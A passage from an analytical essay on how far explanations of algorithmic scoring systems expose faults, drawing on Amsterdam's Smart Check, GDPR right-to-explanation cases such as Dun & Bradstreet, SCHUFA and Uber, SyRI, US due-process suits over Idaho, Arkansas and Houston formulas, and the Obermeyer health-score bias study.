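The city preferred the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. The third row shows the opposite disparity, since flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken.

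Someone reading the 15 curves would have struggled to predict any of these figures. Suppose the model adds risk for having several past addresses. Suppose also that, among people whose applications are correct, 30% of migrants and 15% of Dutch citizens have several. The curve would look the same if the percentages were reversed. A reader would need to know how the inputs are distributed in each group to see the disparity, and the quickest way to find it is to run the model on real applicants.

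The developers reweighted the training cases until the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. Outcome testing prompted this change, which was another grade 2. The city then tried the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at choosing whom to investigate.

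In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, ended the pilot. Some project staff had wanted another year to improve the model, but he later told the council that he would have found an algorithm with such bias very difficult to justify. This is a clear grade 3 decision about a transparent model, and statistics from the pilot prompted it.

A validator who read the documentation more carefully might have prevented one of the problems by warning that the model would flag too many people. The documentation showed that more than half of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse thinks raising the cut-off score would easily have fixed this problem, but not the bias.

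Outcome testing also had a gap, because the city hadn't looked at whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to flag parents wrongly, and that the correction for nationality had made this worse. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, last edited in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still presents it as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

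Bias remained after Amsterdam stopped the model. The city went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Pulitzer Center also reports that Amsterdam and other cities had used an older system, the Fraud Scorecard, whose risk factors included gender and neighbourhood. A reader could have objected to those inputs immediately, but the system dated back more than 20 years. The cities eventually discontinued it, but without a documented reason, the withdrawal can't be counted as a case where reading a model stopped it.

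### Rudin's argument and the accuracy objection

Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations, and in a statement published by the US Senate she called two popular tools for producing them, LIME and SHAP (which is based on Shapley values), ineffective and untrustworthy. She recommends transparent models instead, and calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She reasons that many different models usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well, and that with so many, there is likely to be one that people can read.

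The main reply is that somebody still has to find that model, and the familiar transparent ones can be much less accurate. *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups* criticizes linear models such as logistic regression on these grounds, because they assume that risk rises or falls in a straight line. Temperature doesn't fit that assumption, since very low and very high readings are both dangerous. The Münster results support the criticism: logistic regression had an AUC of 0.587, compared with 0.665 for gradient boosting.

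But the additive model in Münster did as well as gradient boosting, and Caruana and colleagues found much the same on two medical problems:

| Method | Readable? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, hospital readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
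| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The table doesn't include the neural networks from the 1990s, but a lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put them close to the additive models. So Rudin seems to be right that, for records made up of meaningful columns, a hospital loses little accuracy by choosing a readable model, as long as the model is a modern one.

Additive models do worse when the answer depends on combinations of many inputs. *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) gives the extreme example of parity, where the task is to say whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. Any group of digits that leaves one out gives no information about the answer, so a model built from single digits and pairs can't do better than guessing on a long string. Recognising an object in a photograph also depends on combinations of many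 pixels, none of which means much alone.

An additive model can also be too large to read in practice. The readmission model in the table had more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues showed only the six most important for each of three patients. A doctor could use such a list to question one forecast, but she could easily miss a curve like the one for asthma if it never ranked in the top six for any patient she looked at.

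Even a short model helps only if its readers know enough to object. Doctors recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse. Amsterdam's staff did not know how many past addresses to expect from an honest applicant. The section "Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors" covers tests of whether people notice a transparent model's mistakes.

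## Explanations ordered under European data protection law

The doctors in Münster and the city staff in Amsterdam could inspect their own models. But when a company uses software to refuse someone a phone contract or lock them out of a job, that person has to ask the company how the software works, and the company may refuse to explain. In the European Union, the person can then go to a regulator or a court under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

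### Two articles of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

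Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a company must tell a person, on request, whether it makes fully automated decisions about her that have serious effects. If it does, it must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. This right covers decisions in any field, including work, whereas ECOA requires US lenders to give reasons only for credit decisions.

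Suppose the car lender operated in Vienna and its tree program refused an applicant by itself. She could ask for the program's logic. But if a loan officer read the score, weighed it and could overrule it, the lender could argue that Article 22 didn't apply and that it didn't have to explain the logic to her. A lender that doesn't want to explain its program therefore has a reason to have an employee sign off on the program's decisions, whether or not the employee looks at them closely.

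Neither article obliges a company to repair a model when an explanation reveals a fault. The lender can reverse one refusal and leave the model unchanged. A case can therefore succeed by getting the person an explanation, by changing her outcome, or by getting the company to change the system. Only a change to the system can reach grade 2 or 3 on the effect scale.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

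An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a woman because it judged her credit too poor for a payment of €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by a credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The woman, known in the EU proceedings as CK, took the matter to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency appealed, claiming it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

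On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency and gave it two weeks to explain the logic or give adequate reasons why it couldn't. The agency had already told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had reported a score that showed very good credit. That score was hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month. Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the Vienna administrative court that later took up the case, thought it highly likely that the agency's information was untrue.

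The 2019 ruling was final, but the agency supplied nothing more. CK asked the city of Vienna, which enforces such orders, to make the agency comply. In January 2020 the city refused, saying the agency had already done enough. CK appealed to the Vienna court, which considered that the city was not entitled to reassess a final ruling.

An Austrian enforcement order must state exactly what the company has to do, so that everyone can tell when it has complied. The court can fine the company for each day of delay only if the order is this exact. "Meaningful information about the logic" isn't, so the court asked a university professor to turn it into a list.

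In February 2022 the professor proposed that the agency disclose the facts about CK it had used, the number it had assigned to each, the formula that combined those numbers into her rating, and the ranges within which different values of a fact received the same number. If her age had received 12 points, for example, she would learn which ages would have received more or fewer.

A formula that reproduces one person's score proves little, because countless other formulas would give the same number. Verwaltungsgericht Wien reports that the professor therefore wanted a list of at least 100 other people whom the agency had scored with the same rule at about the same time. The agency would have to document the calculation for all of them, or for at least 25 chosen by the court, and explain every score the formula failed to reproduce. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the agency's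 computer systems. This would directly test whether an explanation is true to the model, the second of the six steps between an explanation and a repair.

### What a company must explain

The Vienna court was unsure whether EU law allowed it to demand so much, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union. Three years later, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A general description of how credit scoring works would therefore not be enough, and a model's complexity doesn't excuse the company from giving the explanation.

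Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because the judges thought that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be concise and intelligible. They suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed her result. For instance, the agency might tell CK that she scored 430, that the operator wanted 450, and that an address two streets away would have raised her score to 470, which she could object to without any algebra.

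She also wouldn't know whether it was true. The Court of Justice of the European Union pointed out that she could check her personal data under a different part of Article 15, but didn't give her a right to see the 100 comparison cases. It did hold that the agency had to explain any difference between the score reported to her and the one behind the refusal.

Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would put a company's trade secrets at risk. The judges ruled that a country can't decide this in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people. A judge in Vienna could therefore have an expert run the comparison in private. That seems to me better than sending CK the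 formula, because an expert can test it, but the authority or court would need the time and skill to have this done.

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court, so CK won a ruling but still had no explanation. By then more than five years had passed since the two-week deadline. Neither court's account of the case records an adequate explanation, a phone contract or any change to the agency's scoring, so the case is grade 0. Another complainant also had to wait, because the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, the federal court that had ruled for CK in 2019, put that complaint on hold until the Luxembourg ruling.

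The judgment may have affected the industry's paperwork. In March 2025 the Austrian data protection authority wrote to the credit agencies' trade body to draw its attention to the judgment (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). If agencies rewrote their replies to customers as a result, that change would count as grade 1.

### When a score counts as a decision

Dun & Bradstreet calculated CK's score, but the phone company turned her down. Credit agencies could therefore argue that they only supplied information and made no decisions. Blasek (2025) describes how a borrower can go back and forth between bank and agency without getting an explanation. The bank refuses her because of her score but can't explain it, and the agency offers only general information because it has made no decision. In 2014 Germany's highest civil court had also allowed SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency, to keep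 its formula and weights secret.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a German woman who had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a negative score. SCHUFA wouldn't tell her how it had weighted her data. The judges held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender's response depends heavily on it. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that they were influenced by the agency being best placed to explain the score.

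The ruling left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it, as Hoffmann (2023) observed in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*. The score clearly decides the matter if a bank refuses every applicant below 500, but this is less obvious if the bank accepts a third of them after looking at their income. An applicant wouldn't normally know the bank's acceptance rate.

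SCHUFA has since announced a simpler score based on twelve criteria that consumers can look up. Replacing its older scores with this one would count as at least grade 2, a larger effect than any documented at Dun & Bradstreet. The judgment probably added to the pressure on SCHUFA, but it didn't order a new score, and SCHUFA had already faced public criticism of its secrecy for years. There is no sign that anyone found a fault in the old score by reading an explanation of it and then got the fault fixed.

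In Austria, agencies continued to dispute whether the right applied to them. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes an agency that denied making automated decisions. The court disagreed because other companies relied substantially on the agency's scores when deciding on contracts.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since made it harder for people to win such disputes. The case began in April 2021, when a man asked a credit agency for the information it held on him. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic, and a lower court upheld the order in November 2025. The lower court found that a mail-order company had looked up the man's score in April 2019, and that a bad score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments.

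On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that ruling because the lower court had not established that the retailer took any particular decision about this man. The possibility that it had was not enough. More than five years after his request, he no longer had an order entitling him to an explanation. The requirement to establish a particular decision follows the wording of Article 22, but customers may find it hard to show that one was taken. An online shop that hides the invoice option from a customer may never tell him that it refused him anything, and the evidence of why it hid the option is on the shop's computers.

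A truthful explanation could damage an agency. In June 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb announced a class action against CRIF, another large credit agency. In *Secret scoring* (2026), noyb, which is a party to the dispute, claims that CRIF's score is based mainly on address, gender and age for 90% of the people affected. If that is right, a customer would need no training to recognise the problem, whereas readers needed medical knowledge to see what was wrong with the asthma rule.

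### Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used the same articles to challenge decisions about their work. Many of them drove in Britain, but they sued in Amsterdam, where both companies had their European businesses.

Drivers won two early rulings in 2021. In March a district court ordered Ola to be more open about the data behind suspensions and wage penalties, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* (2021). In April the court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers it had dismissed after its systems detected supposed fraud. The blog reports that Uber had given these drivers no further explanation and no chance to appeal. The April order could have changed the drivers' outcomes, but they obtained it without learning how the fraud detection worked. Uber did not take part in the case, so the ruling hardly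 tested its system.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three more considered judgments on 4 April 2023. One concerned drivers whom Uber had locked out of its app for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the drivers received a notice and lost a significant part of their income. Uber maintained that its staff had reviewed the flagged accounts, but the judges found that in some cases this human involvement was too slight to take the decision outside Article 22. On this reading, a company can't avoid the article just by having an employee confirm the software's decision.

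The second judgment dealt with how Uber matched drivers with passengers, set prices and calculated ratings, according to WageIndicator. Worker Info Exchange, which supported the drivers, said in a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that Uber had to explain how it used drivers' data and profiles to set pay and allocate work. The third judgment required Ola to give meaningful information about its "fraud probability score" and its profiles of drivers' earnings, and to disclose the performance tags it attached to individual drivers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) notes that the judges also refused to let the companies cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining a decision.

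Winning in court did not get drivers prompt disclosure. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the April order in the case of two dismissed drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. Eurofound puts the penalty at €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. At that daily rate, another year of non-compliance would have cost Uber only about €1.5 million. A company might prefer to pay if it thinks its fraud detection would be worth less once drivers understood it.

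The clearest result of these cases is the penalty, which is neither an explanation nor a change to the system. None of these accounts describes a change to Uber's fraud detection, Uber's pricing or Ola's scores, so the documented effect on the software is grade 0. Any changes the companies made privately while preparing their answers would not appear in these accounts.

The drivers had one advantage over CK, which was that an organisation could collect explanations from hundreds of them. A single driver who learns that cancelled trips raised his fraud score can say why he cancelled them, but he can't tell whether the software makes the same mistake about others. An organisation with hundreds of explanations could check. That would combine explanation with outcome testing, but it requires companies to answer the requests.

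### SyRI, the system that judges could not check

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) linked tax, benefits, debt and other records from different public bodies to pick out people to investigate for possible fraud. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, partly because it thought people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. Human rights groups, a trade union federation and others sued the state.

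On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges considered the GDPR's principles but based their ruling on the Convention. They accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but they couldn't verify how the risk model worked or whether it was biased against people in the poorer neighbourhoods where the government had used it. The government didn't appeal and stopped using SyRI.

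The SyRI case is grade 3, the only documented withdrawal in the European cases here, and it happened without an explanation. The people SyRI flagged didn't learn how it had assessed them, and the court didn't establish that it had assessed them wrongly. Secrecy was a central reason for the ruling, but the judges also objected to the amount of data used and the weak safeguards. If the government had published the model, the court might have allowed it, or somebody might have found a real fault. Smart Check, Amsterdam's later welfare model, was readable but still produced biased results when the city tried it.

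SyRI therefore supports the argument that explanation requirements work by keeping opaque systems out of use, but it provides little evidence of how often an explanation exposes a fault. Stopping SyRI also took a different kind of lawsuit from CK's. The groups that sued over SyRI asked the judges to rule on the law that permitted the whole system, while CK asked for information about her own score, which is all a complete victory would have given her.

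### The law in late 2026

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation. It covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as most systems for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. A person seriously affected by a decision based on such a system can ask the organisation using it, such as a bank, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a loan officer was involved in the decision. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. A bank could also describe the part a credit score played without saying how the credit agency calculated it.

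It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agreed a later timetable for the rules on high-risk systems, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the duties for the uses that Article 86 covers to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. Article 86 is in a separate chapter of the Act, so its date may not have moved. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the chapter with the later date, and a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

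People may also not know they have anything to ask about. The Act separately requires companies to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. The May agreement also set a new date for that duty, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change, says it would turn the article from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something closer to a permission with conditions. Companies would find it easier to defend fully automated refusals, though Article 15(1)(h) would still require them to explain the logic. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states' negotiators then dropped the change from a draft compromise. The Council of the EU was discussing a second compromise in April 2026, and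 Article 22 appears to remain in force unamended.

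## American lawsuits that forced public bodies to disclose a formula

American law has no general equivalent of the GDPR's right to an explanation, but the Fourteenth Amendment forbids state and local governments from taking someone's property without due process of law. Courts count certain benefits and contracted jobs as property, so a state that cuts a disabled person's care, or a school district that dismisses a teacher, may have to defend the formula behind the decision. People in Idaho, Arkansas and Houston have sued over formulas that public bodies had withheld from them.

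### How due process leads to an inspection

Due process includes a fair chance to respond. Suppose a state agency cuts a disabled woman's yearly care budget from $42,000 to $34,000. If its letter gives only the new figure, she doesn't know what to dispute. If the letter says the assessor now thinks she can dress herself, she can bring evidence that she still needs help.

The Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) determines how much more the agency must show. A judge weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government.

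A good letter would satisfy many judges without anyone examining the formula. Plaintiffs usually get to inspect the formula through *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other side's lawyers question its staff under oath. The plaintiffs can then hire expert witnesses to recalculate the figures. If the formula is a trade secret, the judge can let the experts read the formula itself on condition that they keep it confidential.

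A refused borrower can't use this route against a private car lender, because the Fourteenth Amendment binds only government.

### Idaho's budget spreadsheet

Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, pays for some Idahoans with developmental disabilities to live at home instead of in an institution. The roughly 3,600 people in this home-care programme challenged how the state set their annual budgets. The *Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) describes the calculation. An assessor recorded how much help a person needed with tasks such as eating and using the toilet, and a spreadsheet turned the answers into dollars. The model was transparent, much like a scorecard with dollars instead of points. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation,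 then made further adjustments.

But the participants had never seen the formula. When budgets dropped sharply, in one case from $52,000 to $34,000, their lawyer, Ritchie Eppink, asked the state how it had calculated them. He told a US Senate committee that the state called the method a "trade secret" (Eppink (2023), in *AI in Government*). Thirteen people sued in 2012, and within weeks the judge ordered the state to disclose its system, which consisted of a few formulas in the hidden cells of an Excel file.

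Eppink's team needed more than the formulas to find out what was wrong with them. The spreadsheet showed how much it deducted for age, but not where that amount came from. The team spent months collecting documents and questioning officials, each of whom said another colleague could explain the cuts. It also paid three experts more than $40,000.

The inspection showed that the state had built the formula from poor data. Officials started with 3,512 people's records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the rest had identity numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and one showed a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the total. (The court puts the loss at 66%, apparently counting from the records left after the first 1,300 were discarded.) One region had too few records for its size. The state also knew it should recalculate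 the formula every year but hadn't.

Some of the strongest evidence came from the tool's results. Staff raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed by hand. The rate for everyone was probably lower, because people with adequate budgets had little reason to ask for a review. But officials estimated that the tool gave up to 15% of participants too little. Neither figure required access to the formula. With enough assessments and budgets, an analyst could have worked out most of the formula's dollar amounts, since the spreadsheet simply added them up. But the budgets alone wouldn't have shown how many records the state had discarded.

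In March 2016, Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. He relied on the data errors as well as the results, so the inspection deserves partial credit for the ruling. In *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017), Eppink said in an interview that the experts had also found basic statistical flaws in the formula. The state's and plaintiffs' experts disagreed about how to repair it, and Winmill left that question open. He ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. An official testified that the state had always meant to test it, but had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

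Years before he ruled on the formula, Winmill blocked the cuts to people's care because the state's letters didn't explain them. A federal appeals court upheld his order in June 2015. The order restored about $30 million a year in assistance, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. This is grade 2 on the effect scale, because the state could no longer use the tool to cut budgets, but it resulted from a missing explanation rather than a ruling that the formula was faulty.

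### Idaho's search for a replacement

In a settlement that Winmill approved in January 2017, the state agreed to replace the tool, aiming to finish within two years. It chose the Supports Intensity Scale, but the publisher wouldn't let participants have the manual, although it sold copies on its website for $130. In August 2023 Winmill ruled that using the assessment to set budgets while hiding the manual "defies logic", according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again. Other states kept using the same assessment. Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) counts 20, plus the District of Columbia.

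The new system may also have had faults. Eppink told the Senate that preliminary data showed its budgets might meet the needs of 23% of people in one group only "somewhat", and of another 23% "not at all". These figures came from testing the results, whereas the dispute that ended the plan was over the manual.

Winmill held the state in contempt in March 2025 for failing to introduce a new tool by his deadline of June 2022. He called the decision a close one in the *Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025). He thought the state's choice of assessment was reasonable, since nobody had foreseen the trouble over the manual, but faulted the state for delaying the launch without asking him. A document published by the Idaho Legislature (January 2026) emphasises instead that the plaintiffs' lawyers raised new concerns in 2022, when the launch was near.

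The state was still choosing an assessment in September 2025. Until the new system is ready, participants keep the highest budget they have had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The state was still using the old tool at the time of the contempt ruling, so the effect was still grade 2 nine years after Winmill found the tool unconstitutional.

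### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of help disabled people needed at home. In January 2016 the state switched to a formula called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorts people by their answers to an assessment. Seven people who sued the state a year later said the switch had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*.

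Some of the reported faults were crude. The Center for Progressive Reform describes an amputee who lost hours for having no "foot problems". The patient could have recognised that mistake without any expertise after seeing the assessment and how it affected the hours. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that litigation had also exposed two coding errors. The software omitted some diabetes-related problems and mishandled cerebral palsy, which mostly lowered people's hours. A patient couldn't easily have found these errors from a letter, but someone with access to the software could have tested for them without reading the code, by changing the diagnosis in a test case and checking whether the hours changed.

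In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the formula because it hadn't given the public adequate notice before adopting the rules, according to Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). His ruling didn't depend on the formula's faults. Public notice might still have helped to catch them, because nurses and patients could have objected to the formula before it took effect, as Amsterdam's welfare recipients did to the inputs of Smart Check.

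The state tried to keep the formula by passing an emergency rule the same week. A spokeswoman quoted in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018) said the ordinary process would have taken months and left thousands waiting for services. Griffen blocked the emergency rule too and held the state in contempt. The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in April 2019 (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019). By then the state had adopted a new rule and Griffen had lifted his ban on the old one. The ban was a grade 2 effect, but its recorded reason was a procedural failure.

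### Teacher scores in Houston

Houston's school district used a formula to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The software company SAS compared the test-score growth of each teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, to get an index. If the standard error was 2 points, a teacher whose pupils fell 4.02 points short of the average would have an index of −2.01, and the district would rate her "well below" average. If they fell 3.98 points short, her index would be −1.99 and her rating only "below". The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

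SAS kept the formula secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' union sued in 2014. Its expert got far more access to the code than any teacher would have had, but he still couldn't reproduce the scores. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas compares the teachers to two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. The controllers couldn't have their samples retested because the samples no longer existed, and an appeals court overturned their dismissals. Judge Stephen Smith ruled that the teachers likewise needed a way to check their scores, and allowed their claim to go to trial.

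The opinion doesn't identify any score that SAS calculated wrongly. The district admitted that mistakes could happen and that it wouldn't promptly correct them, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change other teachers' scores.

The union's experts alleged faults in the method, such as bias against teachers of certain types of classes and scores that varied too much. Outsiders could study problems like these without the formula. *The SAS Education Value-Added Assessment System (SAS® EVAAS®)* (Amrein-Beardsley and Collins, 2012) had examined the system's effects on Houston teachers two years before the lawsuit. But Smith dismissed the claim based on these faults. He held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" that have some rational connection to a legitimate goal. One of the union's own experts had accepted that the scores were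 correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The teachers could go to trial only because they had no way to check the scores.

The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, and it settled with the union in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended dismissals based on such scores in practice, because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard. This case is grade 3. The lawsuit may have influenced the decision to end the contract, but the district could have had other reasons. As with SyRI in the Netherlands, the system's legal problems came more from its secrecy than from any fault found in it.

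### How much credit the inspections deserve

These cases look like the best evidence that explanations catch faults, because the lawyers who read the explanations had advantages that most readers lack. Their clients were losing care or jobs, so the lawyers had good reason to look for mistakes. They could hire experts, and a judge could make the other side answer. JPMorgan's reviewers were under pressure to approve the trading model, whereas Eppink's experts worked for people who wanted the formula overturned. Such experts may exaggerate small flaws, but the state can hire its own expert to reply.

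However, in all three places people sued because of results they could already see, such as smaller budgets, fewer hours or bad ratings. Only the Idaho judge rested his decision partly on defects that the inspection had uncovered, and he also cited results. I would count Idaho as a partial success for explanation, but I wouldn't say that explanation caught a fault in Houston. The doctors in Münster are a clearer example, since they edited their model without waiting for a patient to complain.

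Other challenges to official formulas achieved less. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a computerised risk score in sentencing, as long as the score didn't decide the sentence, even though its maker kept the weights secret. In *Cook v. Bennett* (2015), Florida teachers objected to a rating formula based on a test that their pupils hadn't taken or that didn't cover their subjects. The problem was clear without expert help, but a federal appeals court still accepted the formula as rational.

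In *Trout v. Knox County Board of Education* (2016), Tennessee teachers who hadn't received bonuses sued. The judge accepted the use of scores with a 68% confidence level because plaintiffs in a civil trial need only 51% certainty to win. The two percentages measure different things, but the judge's reasoning shows how little a statistical objection may achieve when the law requires only that a formula be rational.

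Many disputes never reach a judge. Eppink called it "a lucky coincidence" that his clients found him when he had time for their case and was naive enough to demand an explanation. If he had accepted the "trade secret" reply, there would be no record of the discarded data.

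## How faults in deployed algorithms were found

The Idahoans who sued over their care budgets knew something was wrong before anyone opened the spreadsheet. We can see how common that order of events is by starting from known faults and finding who first noticed each one.

The table below covers systems that an organisation used on real people in health care, welfare, criminal justice or employment, and that had a documented fault with a record of how it was found. The table excludes Amazon's recruiting tool, because there is no record of how its fault was found, and Amsterdam's welfare model, because it never got past a pilot. Without Amazon's tool, the table has no case from employment. It also omits the Idaho and Arkansas formulas, which qualify but were described earlier. The cases are well known and not a random sample, because no register of faults exists to sample from.

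| System | Fault | Who found it | Method | Did anyone look inside? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health-risk score | Underestimated Black patients' needs | Academic researchers | Compared the health of Black and white patients with equal scores | Yes, at what it predicted | 1 |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Missed two-thirds of sepsis cases | Researchers at a hospital that used it | Compared alerts with diagnoses | Only at its definition of sepsis | 2, cause unproven |
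| Epic sepsis model, version 2 | Many false alarms | Researchers at four health systems | Compared alerts with diagnoses | Not to find the fault | 0 |
| COMPAS reoffending score | Unequal error rates (disputed as a fault) | Journalists | Compared scores with later arrests | No, the formula was secret | 0 |
| Dutch childcare benefit risk model | Treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk | Parents, a lawyer and journalists, then the privacy regulator | Complaints, then a check of the inputs | Yes, the regulator | 3 |
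| Robodebt, Australia (simple rule) | Created false debts by averaging income | Benefit recipients and their lawyers | Compared debts with payslips | Yes, the rule was known | 3 |
| MiDAS, Michigan (simple rules) | Accused innocent people of fraud | Claimants and their lawyers | Appeals, then a review of past cases | Yes, afterwards | 2 |

### The health score that predicted costs

American hospitals and insurers use commercial scores to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The score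 didn't use race as an input.

The researchers first found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff for automatic selection with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

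That comparison *detected* the fault, or showed that something was wrong. To *diagnose* it, or find out why it happened, the researchers needed to know what the developers had trained the model to predict. The model predicted the next year's medical spending, and by that measure the score looked fair. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average the following year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had more difficulty getting care. A model that predicted spending accurately would therefore underestimate how ill they were.

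Obermeyer and colleagues tested this diagnosis by training three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the prediction target:

| Prediction target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
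| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The model's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the model's target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The paper reports plans to build the improvement into a later version but does not report that version's release, so the documented effect is grade 1.

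Knowing why the score was unfair made this repair possible. If the hospital had known only that it was unfair, it might have tried a lower cut-off for Black patients, which would have raised legal problems and left the target as it was. The useful fact, that the score predicted spending, was in one line of documentation. A feature attribution would probably have listed past spending and serious diagnoses, which a doctor would expect to see in a measure of need. Even someone who read the whole formula would have found nothing wrong with it as a forecast of spending.

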